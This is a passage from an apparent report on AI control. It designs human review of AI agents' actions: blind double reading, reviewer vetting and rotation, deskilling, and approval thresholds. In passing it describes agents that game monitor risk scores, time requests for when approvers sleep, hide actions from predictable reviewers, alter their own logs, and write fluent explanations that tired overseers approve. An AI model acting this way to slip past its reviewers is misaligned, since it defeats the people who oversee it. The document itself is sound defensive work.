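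The other three men each knew that someone had already declared a match, and a panel of fingerprint experts concluded that this knowledge had "tainted" the later examinations. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), however, found too little evidence that the verification procedure had biased Massey, who refused to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning. Massey had waited for the original inked prints instead of relying on screen images, and his career didn't depend on Green. Wieners admitted that his respect for the two examiners had biased his review, but he was not the official verifier.

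The Inspector General also thought it significant that Moses had made the same mistake, because he had no reason to protect the FBI. But Moses, though independent, knew the FBI's conclusion. He later said that after he had found eight matching features, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error is good evidence that the mistake didn't require loyalty to colleagues, but much weaker evidence that someone who didn't know the FBI's conclusion would have made it too.

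Blinding might not have been enough, since the two men's prints were unusually similar. The Office of the Inspector General found that up to ten features of the print matched both Mayfield and Daoud. The computer searched more than 47 million people's records for the closest matches, so it was likely to find the people whose prints an examiner would most easily confuse. A monitor creates a similar problem in AI control, because the harmless cases it flags are often the ones that look most harmful. Green also listed five features that didn't exist in Daoud's print. He had apparently seen them in the blurred image only after looking at Mayfield's clear prints. A blind verifier would also have had Mayfield's prints in front of him, and could have made the same error.

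The unit had a warning sign before the case. Wieners had run it since 2001, and in that time it had made thousands of identifications without his ever having to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. The examiners may have been very careful, but the second check may also have been catching almost none of their mistakes.

The FBI's internal reviewers proposed blind verification, in which the verifier wouldn't know which prints the first examiner had matched, or whether he had matched any. To make this work, they wanted to mix in decoy prints and to have up to 10% of the blind packages contain no match. But they planned to blind only one verification per laboratory report. The Office of the Inspector General objected that verifiers would know which one was blind and could relax for the rest. It preferred to put decoys into a small share of all verifications, and to have someone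 other than the first examiner choose them.

It also criticised the plan to "resolve" disagreements between examiners. A verifier who expects disagreement to lead to a formal dispute, in which someone will turn out to be wrong, has a reason to accept the match or let a colleague persuade him. The Inspector General suggested having new examiners start over. Later slides on the website of NIST, the American standards agency, describe a blind verification policy for single conclusions in a case and a requirement that verifiers document their own analysis separately.

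### Testing whether blinding helps

The Mayfield case is one error, so we can't tell from it how much blinding improves a second check. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this with a task that imitated reading mammograms. Participants searched 320 noisy images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them, and had to ignore the letter F.

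In the first experiment, the second inspectors couldn't see what the first had marked. People who worked alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Neither member of a pair searched for less time than people working alone. First inspectors found 50% of the targets and second inspectors 46%. If their misses had been independent, pairs would have found 73%, so the misses were nearly independent. The letters were in random places, and many misses probably depended on where someone happened to look. Reviewers of an agent's actions are likely to miss the same things more often, because a well-hidden action is hard for everyone to spot.

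In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner but that a script had placed. The script marked every target in the first three-quarters of the images and none in the last quarter, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. The second inspectors spent 21% less time on each image than the first inspectors, but they found 34% of the unmarked targets in the last quarter, almost the same as people working alone (36%). Over those images, pairs found 67% of the targets, compared with 70% for the blinded pairs in the first experiment.

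This is surprisingly weak support for blinding. The groups had only about 20 people each, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed, but a large one seems unlikely in this task. Cymek describes an earlier study with a different result. People in that study had to do three tasks at once, and second inspectors checked much less only if they could see a reliable partner's ratings. A reviewer with a long queue has a similar reason to save effort. Cymek also cites a Dutch study of breast screening in which blinded second readings found marginally more cancers and raised slightly more false alarms.

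Blinding is still worth having because, once a company has decided to pay for a second reader, the software only has to hide the first verdict. Blinding also makes the second verdict easier to interpret, since agreement can't come from copying.

### Double reading in breast screening

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the Australian state of Victoria, a third breaks the tie if they disagree. According to Cymek, some studies found that two readers detect slightly more cancers than one, others found no gain, and in one the additional false alarms outweighed the extra cancers.

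A second reader also takes time that could be spent on planted test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the 2016 experiment mentioned earlier, compared these two uses of time. In one condition, pairs of students searched the same images, 4% of which contained a target, and a third student settled disagreements. In the other, only one student searched each image at first, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%.

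The planted images led students to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms. With realistic imitations of tumours, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ stayed roughly the same. The experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, and it can't settle which method is better for professionals. The software company needs some planted examples anyway to measure its catch rate.

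A large Swedish trial, MASAI, tested whether every mammogram needs two readers. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI support. Lund University explains that the AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

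| | Double reading | AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The difference in the catch rate was statistically significant, but the difference in cancers between screenings was not. The trial was designed to show only that AI support was not meaningfully worse on the second measure, and it did. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% in earlier results from the trial. That is roughly 1.1 readings per examination instead of two.

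The trial is strong evidence that a screening programme can drop most second readings without missing more cancers if it chooses well which ones to keep. The AI support group still had second readings for high-risk examinations, so the trial doesn't show that second readings are useless. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right examinations and how much came from the AI's marks.

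The software company can copy the practice of giving only some cases a second reader, but it shouldn't choose them by the monitor's score alone. Unlike a tumour, a misaligned agent might try to get a low risk score, and every harmful action that scored low would then have only one reader.

### A procedure for double review

The company should instead choose cases for a second reading by how much damage a miss could do, so all 30 of the day's held cases should have two readers. A random tenth of the 150 cases in the later batch should also have two, to find out what single readers miss there. At 20 minutes for each held case and six for each case in the later batch, the second readings add 11.5 hours of work a day, enough for about three reviewers. Reading all 180 cases a second time would add 25 hours.

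The second reviewer should start from the original request and the logs, just as the first did. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the practice in hospitals, similarly advises that the second nurse should check the dose against the original order before looking at anything the first nurse worked out. At the software company, neither reviewer should see the other's verdict, notes or name, or know whether a case has another reviewer.

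The second reviewer should read a case even when the first has already escalated it. If escalated cases skipped the second reading, a reviewer who noticed that she was reading second would know that her colleague had found nothing wrong. Skipping them would also save only a twentieth of the second readings if reviewers escalate about 5% of cases. It is better to put the case in both reviewers' queues at once and alert the approver as soon as either escalates it. The other reviewer still records a verdict, and a held action doesn't have to wait for two readings in a row.

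Phone calls can reveal the first verdict to the second reviewer. If both reviewers call the employee who set the task, he may tell the second that he has already explained everything to the first. He may also mislead both in the same way if he is repeating something the agent told him. The first reviewer should therefore record the employee's exact answer without her opinion of it. The second reviewer can read that answer after giving her own initial verdict, then look for confirmation elsewhere, such as in the logs or from another employee.

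If either reviewer refuses to allow a held action, it should go to the approver. There are only 30 held cases a day, so at the usual rate this rule adds only one or two false alarms a day. For the random sample from the later batch, a third reviewer who doesn't know the first two verdicts can settle disagreements, because the company can still undo these actions.

Reviewers shouldn't have to agree, and the company shouldn't count a disagreement as a mistake by either of them. Both verdicts should stay on record, whatever the approver decides. Otherwise reviewers will learn to guess what their colleagues would say.

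To measure how independent the reviewers are, the company can send every planted harmful case to two of them. At 27 plants a day, this takes another 2.7 hours of reading and produces 324 double readings in 12 days. If each reviewer misses 30%, both should miss about 29 of the 324 if their misses are independent, and about 63 if the correlation is 0.5. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the correlation from B, the share that both miss:

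ρ = (B − q²) / (q(1 − q))

The test team should also calculate this correlation separately for easy and hard plants. If it almost disappears within each group, the reviewers are mostly missing the same plants because those plants are hard, and stricter blinding won't help. Giving the reviewers different starting points might help. One could work forward from the employee's request while the other works back from the data the agent touched. Nobody seems to have tested this on reviewers of AI agents, but the company could do so with its own plants.

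If the correlation stays high within each group, reviewers may be seeing each other's verdicts, discussing open cases or relying on the same shortcut. The disagreement rate on ordinary cases is a quicker check. If two independent reviewers each raise false alarms on 5% of harmless cases, they should disagree on 9.5% of them, or about four of the 45 cases that get two reviewers each day. A month with almost no disagreements would be a reason to investigate.

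## Choosing, training and rotating reviewers

A second reader adds little if neither reader understands the agents' work or feels free to reject it. After sorting its cases and adding second readings, the software company needs about ten reviewers a day, which means employing 17 people. It has to choose these people, maintain their skills and keep them from growing too close to the agents and teams whose work they judge.

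### Knowledge, independence and resistance to pressure

The reviewer in the payments case caught the problem because she could read the report's code. Ideally, a reviewer knows the work well enough to have done it herself. The company should test candidates on real cases, because the airport studies found large differences between people doing the same job. A half-day test with 40 old cases, 20 of them harmful, would measure a candidate's catch rate only to within about 20 percentage points. That is precise enough to turn away people who miss most of the harmful cases, but not to rank the good candidates.

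Reviewers should also have nothing to gain from an approval. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a list of nuclear companies whose shares certain employees may not own. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reports that 11 employees were found within a year to own such shares, in each case only because the employee reported it. In its completed investigations, the Office found no evidence that these employees had worked substantially on matters involving those companies.

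A software company can't copy this rule exactly, since its reviewers depend on the company's success whether or not they own shares. But it can make sure their pay doesn't depend on how much work the agents finish, and keep them from reviewing agents they helped build. That separation conflicts with the need for reviewers who know the work, because the people who know the sales reports best usually come from the sales team. One compromise is to hire them as reviewers but have them review other teams' agents for the first year.

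Interviewers can't easily judge how well a candidate will resist outside pressure. The Inspector General describes a 2019 meeting at which outside parties asked NRC managers to halt a series of safety experiments, and a manager stopped them the same day. The NRC later ran the experiments under essentially the same procedures, which duplicated about $377,000 of costs. The manager had agreed with the visitors' concerns, so stopping the experiments may have been an honest mistake, but agency policy discouraged technical discussions at that kind of meeting. Rules about who may contact a reviewer, and a record of every contact, probably protect her better than a strong personality. The company can still add a phone call from an impatient manager to the half-day test and see whether the candidate changes her verdict without learning anything new.

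A reviewer can be hard to influence without being hostile. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism, as shown by a pattern of actions. Managers must watch each inspector at work at least once a year if practicable, and they check, among other things, whether the inspector independently verifies what the plant's staff say. In AI control, a reviewer who distrusts every agent would raise many false alarms.

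### Vetting and its costs

Reviewers see confidential data and learn which kinds of harm the monitor handles badly, so someone might try to bribe or threaten them. Nuclear employers deal with similar risks through personnel reliability programmes. The US Department of Energy's programme covers people who work with nuclear weapons or the material for them. These workers need a high-level security clearance, take random drug and alcohol tests, and every year go through a supervisor's review, a medical and psychological assessment and a security review. A supervisor with a safety or security concern about a worker must take them off these duties while others investigate. The checks continue after hiring because a reliable employee can later fall into debt or start drinking heavily.

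Sabotage is so rare that it is hard to measure how much these programmes prevent. Their drawbacks are easier to see. Employees have to disclose medical and financial details to their employer, and some may avoid treatment for depression because they fear losing their duties. Good candidates may decide not to apply, and those who do apply have to wait for clearance.

Most of this would be excessive for people who read sales reports. The company could check their identity, work history and conflicts of interest before hiring, and ask them to declare conflicts again every year. It could reserve financial and criminal record checks, where the law allows them, for reviewers with access to especially sensitive systems and for the team that writes the planted test cases. An organisation whose agents work with dangerous pathogens would have reason to go further. In every case, temporary removal from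 the queue should carry no penalty, or reviewers will hide the problems the employer most needs to know about.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Even well-chosen reviewers may get worse at the job. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to human operators, who watch the system and take over when it fails. Operators who only watch get little practice, so their skills fade. But when the system fails, something unusual has probably happened, and they need more skill than they did when they ran everything by hand.

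Bainbridge also pointed out that early automated plants depended on operators who had learned by running the plant manually, and that the next generation would not have that experience. Today's reviewers at the software company may have written sales reports for years. If agents write all the reports from now on, reviewers hired in five years may never have written one.

The argument applies less directly to reviewers than to pilots or plant operators, because a reviewer only has to recognise that something is wrong with the agent's work, not take over the task. But she needs some of the same knowledge to recognise a problem as to do the task herself, and she may not notice when that knowledge fades. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that oversight can weaken in this way long before any particular failure gets through.

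### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics had lost skill after the clinics introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided performance before and after its introduction.

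In the three months before doctors started using the tool, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of examinations done without the tool. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the catch rate of the company's reviewers fell by the same proportion, about a fifth, it would drop from 70% to 55%.

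Lost skill may not explain the whole drop. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each search took. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, which could be partly chance. Even with the tool on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations. That is surprising if the tool helps as much as earlier trials suggest, so something else may have changed as well.

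Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to forget how to spot a polyp, and they still did almost half of their examinations without the tool. They may have become less attentive instead. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the Polish study's findings. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring. The Polish study is still a good reason to measure reviewers' skill regularly, though it is a weak basis for predicting how fast that skill will decline.

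### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) takes a stronger position than Budzyń and colleagues. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who use AI for long periods get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning what they read. They become worse at noticing problems, so they intervene less and understand even less of what the system is doing.

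Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on people's approvals, and tired overseers approve fluent explanations, the agent will learn to write more of them. The explanations then become easier to skim, which weakens oversight further. The software company can break this loop by having someone separately check reviewers' approvals before using them to train agents.

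One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues consider is that the effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. For evidence of harm, they cite users' reports and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither is strong evidence about dedicated reviewers. The people in Yu and colleagues' study who approved more agent-written code over the months were also adapting, but perhaps by trusting agents too much.

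In response to another objection, Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs help, but argue that they won't solve the problem because people seldom study explanations closely and an explanation can itself anchor them to a wrong answer. Tools also can't fix long shifts or a reviewer's lack of subject knowledge. This reply fits the experiments with web-browsing agents, in which a checklist made people more confident in wrong answers but hardly more accurate.

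The last objection is that well-aligned agents won't need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on people's preferences can reward agreeable answers over correct ones. The objection is weak in AI control anyway, since control assumes that alignment may have failed.

Mitchell and colleagues are mostly writing about people who use an agent for their own work while overseeing it. A dedicated reviewer gets no practice at writing sales reports, but she judges cases every day and may get better at it. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more hidden defects in the second half of the session, after learning how their first solutions had done. So Mitchell and colleagues' slogan probably overstates the danger for reviewers who get good feedback, though it may be about right for those who get none.

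The company can find out which applies to its own staff. A reviewer who gets two planted test cases a day sees about 440 in a working year, enough to measure her catch rate to within about four percentage points. If the test cases stay equally hard, a ten-point drop from one year to the next would show up clearly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data for other purposes. The company should therefore decide in advance who can see individual results and for what purposes.

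### Training and unaided practice

Courses about bias have a poor record so far. The doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice despite their AI course. Because all of them had taken it, the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

The evidence for practice with feedback is better, and includes the improvement Dissanayake and colleagues found among programmers. New reviewers could spend their first two weeks on old cases with known answers. They would write down what could make each action harmful, check for it, and then find out what they had missed. Some of the cases should be harmless, or reviewers will learn that everything in training is suspicious.

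Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI to prevent loss of skill, but they don't report any measured effect of this on people who oversee agents. The Polish doctors worked without the tool in 47% of their examinations and still found fewer adenomas. Unaided work may do little to preserve skill if nobody tells people what they missed.

Under a cautious plan, each reviewer would spend half a day every two weeks doing the same kind of work as the agents by hand, such as building a small sales report from raw data. An experienced colleague would then go through the result with her. This would take 5% of her working time and raise the number of employees needed from 17 to 18. The company could start with half of the team and compare how each half's catch rate changes. If six months of practice makes no difference, the time might be better spent on more old cases.

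### Rotation against monotony

Rotation can mean changing a reviewer's task during the day, moving her to different agents every few months, or choosing at random who reads each case. These changes solve different problems, and evidence that one works is only weak evidence that the others do.

Changing tasks is meant to relieve boredom. In some of the vigilance experiments, people did better when the work was more varied. Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between AI-assisted and unassisted work, but they don't measure how much this helps. A reviewer could read held cases for one session, then write up escalations or help a colleague with training in the next. This has almost no downside as long as she finishes a case before switching. She still needs breaks, and changing tasks won't stop her from growing attached to a team if she keeps seeing that team's cases.

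### Bribery, attachment and capture

A reviewer who has worked with the same sales team for two years may start to think of its managers as friends, or expect favours from them. Regulators call it capture when an inspector starts to serve the people they inspect. A reviewer could be captured in a similar way by an AI agent that is always polite and usually right.

Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested whether changing partners reduces bribery. A journal published the experiment in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. In each of 30 rounds, a participant playing a firm could offer an official up to nine talers, the experiment's currency. If the official accepted, she received three times that amount, with a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything. She then chose between two decisions:

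| Decision | Firm receives | Official receives | Each of 16 other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 36 talers | 36 talers | Loses nothing |
| Corrupt | 56 talers | 30 talers | Loses 3 talers |

The instructions used neutral terms and never mentioned bribery. The corrupt decision cost the official 6 talers whether or not she had taken a bribe, so a purely selfish official would keep any bribe and decide honestly. But with a permanent partner, she could hope that a favour now would bring another bribe in the next round.

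The average bribe offered was 2.93 talers when the same pairs stayed together and 1.65 talers when the computer matched people at random every round. Officials made the corrupt decision in 43.3% of rounds with fixed pairs and 14.3% with random matching. With random matching, they were also less likely to return the favour after being offered a bribe.

Later experiments support rotation's effect on officials more consistently than its effect on firms. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation didn't change how many firms offered bribes, but it led officials to accept fewer bribes and make fewer bad decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when they faced strangers.

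These results apply only partly to AI control. They fit best when the pressure comes from people, such as a sales manager who wants his reports approved. An agent has no money to offer a reviewer, though it could still build up trust over many cases. If ten agents run on the same model, moving a reviewer from one to another may change little, because the agents are likely to write and argue in the same way. Rotation should therefore move reviewers between teams and kinds of work and, where the company uses several models, between agents built on different models.

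### Auditors and nuclear inspectors

In the experiment, a new official was as competent as the old one, but Abbink notes that real rotation brings training costs and a loss of familiarity with the work. Research on auditors gives a better idea of this trade-off. EU law generally makes listed companies, banks and insurers change audit firms after ten years, though countries can allow longer. Italy has required such changes for decades, with a limit of nine years for listed companies. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that the quality of audited accounts in Italy was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

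Leaving a reviewer in place too long may also make her work worse. Carey and Simnett, in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (2006), found that Australian auditors were less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail when the partner in charge had worked with that client for a long time. Both studies are observational, and an audit is a much larger task than a six-minute case. Still, they suggest that a reviewer does her worst work soon after a move, but that leaving her in place indefinitely is also risky.

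The NRC has faced the same choice with resident inspectors, who work full-time at a nuclear plant. For years it limited each posting to seven years. According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), it raised the limit to ten in September 2025 because it had trouble filling the posts. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) points out that the old limit forced inspectors to move house, since they live near the plant. The NRC asked its staff to assess how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not whether inspectors become less objective. The company therefore shouldn't treat ten years as a tested safe limit, because the NRC chose it to ease staffing problems.

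The NRC has other ways to protect inspectors' objectivity. Its *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) says inspectors shouldn't normally return to a plant, and requires at least four years of other assignments before they do. Its *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) requires inspectors at certain fuel plants to spend at least one week a year at another site. These short visits cost far less than a permanent move, and a software company could easily copy them.

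The company's reviewers don't have to move home, so it can rotate them much more often than the NRC does. The main cost is lost knowledge. Suppose that a reviewer catches 60% of harmful cases when she starts with unfamiliar agents, and that this rises steadily to 70% over four weeks. On average, she catches five percentage points fewer during those weeks. If everyone rotates at the same rate and the company has three harmful cases a day, or 1,095 a year, the cost is:

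| Time with each group of agents | Average loss in catch rate | Extra harmful actions missed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 5 points | 55 |
| 3 months | 1.5 points | 17 |
| 6 months | 0.8 points | 8 |
| 12 months | 0.4 points | 4 |

Monthly rotation looks far too frequent. The difference between rotating every six months and every twelve is small enough that even slight attachment to a team could outweigh it. The four-week learning period is a guess, but the company can replace it with a measured figure by comparing reviewers' catch rates on planted cases in the weeks after each move.

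### Making assignments unpredictable

Abbink's experiment is in some ways better evidence for random assignment than for ordinary staff rotation. His firms faced a randomly chosen official in every round, whereas an official who changes jobs every five years has plenty of time to form relationships. Each firm met only three different officials but couldn't tell which one it was facing. This is encouraging for a company with a small team, provided that nobody outside the team can find out which reviewer is handling a case.

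Random assignment also makes it harder to prepare for a particular reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could hide its misbehaviour from her. Similarly, the NRC tells inspectors to avoid a predictable pattern and expects at least 50 hours of inspection a year at each reactor site on nights, weekends and holidays.

At the company, the software should assign each case at random to a reviewer on duty who knows that kind of work. For held cases, which have two reviewers, it can pick the second from everyone on duty. The second reviewer may know less about the subject, but she is less likely to share the first reviewer's habits. Nobody should be able to choose a case or pass it to a friend. If a reviewer doesn't understand a case, she should return it with a reason, and the software should pick someone else.

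### A sample schedule

Suppose the company divides its agents' work into sales and finance, customer messages, and software maintenance, and assigns six of its 18 reviewers to each area.

| When | What happens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | The software chooses the reader at random | Nobody can prepare for a particular reviewer |
| Between reading sessions | Reviewers switch between reading and other work | Relieves monotony |
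| Every two weeks | Each reviewer does half a day of unaided work | Keeps up knowledge of the job |
| Every two months | Two of the six reviewers in each area move to the next one | Limits attachment and capture |
| Every year | Each reviewer renews her declaration of conflicts, and a manager watches her at work | Continues the vetting |

Each reviewer spends six months in an area and returns to it a year later. After every move, four of the six people in an area have at least two months' experience there. If all six moved at once, nobody there would remember, for example, why the agents had sent customer figures to an outside auditor in March.

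The remaining knowledge has to pass through handover notes. The NRC typically allows about three months of overlap between inspectors at fuel plants, and up to 12 months at reactors. Reviewers need much less, because most of their colleagues stay. A note for the sales and finance area might read:

- **Normal work:** These agents read the orders and regions tables every Monday. No current task needs the payments table.
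- **Exception:** On 3 March an agent sent customer totals to the outside auditor. The finance director confirmed this by phone. The permission ended on 31 March.
- **Open question:** An agent has asked twice for access to old contracts. Nobody has confirmed why.
- **Recent change:** The archive moved to a new server on 12 April, so older file paths in the logs no longer work.

The handover note should contain facts the next reviewer can check, each with its date and source. It should not say that an agent is reliable or that a manager always has good reasons, because the new reviewer would then inherit the attachment that rotation is supposed to prevent. Exceptions need an end date, or permission for one audit will slowly extend to every audit. Agents should have no access to the notes.

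During a newcomer's first two weeks, an experienced reviewer should also read each of her cases without either seeing the other's verdict. They can compare their reasoning once both verdicts are recorded. If the newcomer escalates a kind of action that her colleague has been approving for months, the colleague should look at the evidence before assuming that she doesn't yet understand the work.

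## Approving escalations and stopping the system

When a reviewer escalates a case, an approver decides whether to act. The approver reads far fewer cases than the reviewers, but a much larger share of those cases are harmful. Each decision also has bigger consequences, because it can let a harmful action go ahead or stop an agent's legitimate work for hours.

### What reaches the approver

At a 70% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the 600 flagged cases produce about 32 escalations a day. On average, only 2.1 of them (6.6%) are harmful.

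An approver who dismissed every escalation would be right 93% of the time, and there is about an even chance that ten in a row will contain nothing harmful. Careless dismissals therefore rarely get corrected. Programmers learn to click "approve" in much the same way. If the approver dismisses half of the harmful cases, the company stops only 35% of the harmful actions its monitor flags. Reviewers would still score 70% on planted test cases, because the software intercepts those before they reach the approver.

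The test team can detect this by letting one planted case a day reach the approver, again as a record with no live command attached. After 81 days, the team would know the approver's catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

Sorting the cases first also helps. If all three harmful actions were among the 180 cases that people still read after sorting, reading each case once would produce about 11 escalations a day, and 19% of those would involve harmful actions.

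### A second triage

The company could also have a senior reviewer spend five minutes on each of the 32 escalations before the approver sees it. She would look for a legitimate reason that the first reviewer overlooked, such as a permission the finance director had already confirmed. The benefit depends on how well she can separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones:

| | Cases for the approver per day | Harmful cases among them | Share harmful | Harmful cases dropped per day |
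|---|---|---|---|---|
| No triage | 32 | 2.1 | 6.6% | 0 |
| Good triage (keeps 90% of harmful and 20% of harmless cases) | 8 | 1.9 | 24% | 0.2 |
| Weaker triage (keeps 80% of harmful and 40% of harmless cases) | 14 | 1.7 | 12% | 0.4 |

Good triage spares the approver about 114 false alarms for each harmful case it drops, while weaker triage spares about 43. If dropping a harmful case is 59 times as bad as a false alarm, good triage is worthwhile, but weaker triage does more harm than good. The figures for weaker triage may be more realistic, because every harmless case at this stage has already looked harmful to one reviewer.

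The company can avoid dropping any cases by letting the senior reviewer rank them but not close them. If the approver spends ten minutes on each of the top eight and two minutes on each of the other 24, reading takes about two hours a day instead of more than five. The triage takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, so the company saves little labour overall, but the approver has time to phone people and read whole sessions. With good triage, fewer than 1% of the cases in the lower group would be harmful, so a quick look at each is reasonable.

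Automated triage works on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in a second scan. At six minutes per transcript, that review would have taken people 920,000 hours. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about.

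Even good triage can't catch cases that never reach reviewers. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts left out a set in which the model also had internet access. That set included one of the four incidents, from January 2026, and Anthropic came across those transcripts only in August.

### Writing down the threshold

Approvers need to know how likely harm has to be before they stop something. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, M the loss from letting a harmful action through, and F the loss from stopping a harmless one. Stopping the action is better if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. With R = M / F, this becomes:

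p > 1 / (R + 1)

If R is 59, the approver should refuse any action with more than a 1.7% chance of being harmful. The average escalation has a 6.6% chance, so an approver who can't learn more about a case should refuse it. The company would then refuse about 14 harmless actions for each harmful one it stops, but those 14 refusals do less damage than approving one harmful action.

Stronger responses cost more when they turn out to be unnecessary, but they can also prevent more damage. With invented ratios, the company's thresholds might be:

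| Response | Loss it could prevent, relative to the loss from using it needlessly | Use it if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one command | 59 | 1.7% |
| Suspend one agent for a day | 20 | 4.8% |
| Stop all agents for a day | 10 | 9.1% |

With these ratios, the approver should stop every agent even if there is a 90% chance nothing is wrong. Most people would find that hard without a rule that requires it.

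Few people can reliably tell a 2% risk from a 5% one, so the written rules should refer to things the approver can observe. For example:

- Refuse a command if nobody can confirm the reason for it.
- Suspend an agent if it has altered a record of its own actions, or tried another route to something the approver refused.
- Stop all agents built on the same model if two of them do this within a week, or if the logs may be unreliable.

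The company should agree on these rules before it needs them, and the people who would lose money if the system stopped should take part in that discussion. Otherwise, the approver will have to argue about the threshold and the case at the same time.

### The Tumbler Ridge decision

OpenAI had a threshold for contacting the police, and how it applied that threshold in one case has led to a lawsuit. Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenarios involving gun violence. An automated system flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI blocked the account but didn't contact the police. A spokesperson said the activity had not reached the threshold of a "credible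 and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

In February 2026, the user became the prime suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that the provincial government sued the company in September, alleging that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting. Nobody can know what the police would have done after such a call.

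The threshold required the risk to be imminent as well as credible, so a serious threat with no date might not meet it. An AI control team could make the same mistake with an agent that collects permissions over several weeks, since no single step looks urgent. The rules should include a response for cases that are worrying but not urgent, such as restricting the agent's access and having a named person review the case again within a week.

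But one terrible outcome doesn't prove that the threshold was wrong. To judge it fairly, we would need to know how many users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone, and how a police visit would have affected them. The approver's decisions are also hard to judge fairly, because people remember the dangerous case that was missed and forget the harmless ones that looked just like it.

Accounts also differ on who made the decision. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) attributes it to the group of employees, while The Decoder attributes it to management. Futurism (2026) reports that employees urged the company to warn the police and that its leaders chose not to. Recording the approver's name with the decision would settle this kind of question and show whether the people closest to the evidence had disagreed.

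This incident is weak evidence about AI that misbehaves on its own. The danger came from a person, and nothing in these accounts suggests that ChatGPT tried to hide the conversations or influence the employees. OpenAI also had to weigh a customer's privacy, a concern that hardly arises when an approver suspends a software agent. In both settings, though, an automated system can flag the right case, and people can discuss it at length, without preventing the harm.

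### When nobody answers in time

Every escalation needs a default outcome in case the approver is asleep, ill or in a meeting. For a held action, the default should be refusal. The average escalation is about 14 times as likely to be harmless as harmful, so refusing by default is right whenever approving a harmful action is more than 14 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Approving by default would also give an agent an incentive to make its requests at night, when the approver is more likely to be asleep.

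Refusing an action is not enough if it has already run. If a reviewer finds that an agent read customer payments last night, the agent may still have its access while the escalation waits for an approver. If no approver responds within 15 minutes, the software could automatically suspend the agent until one does.

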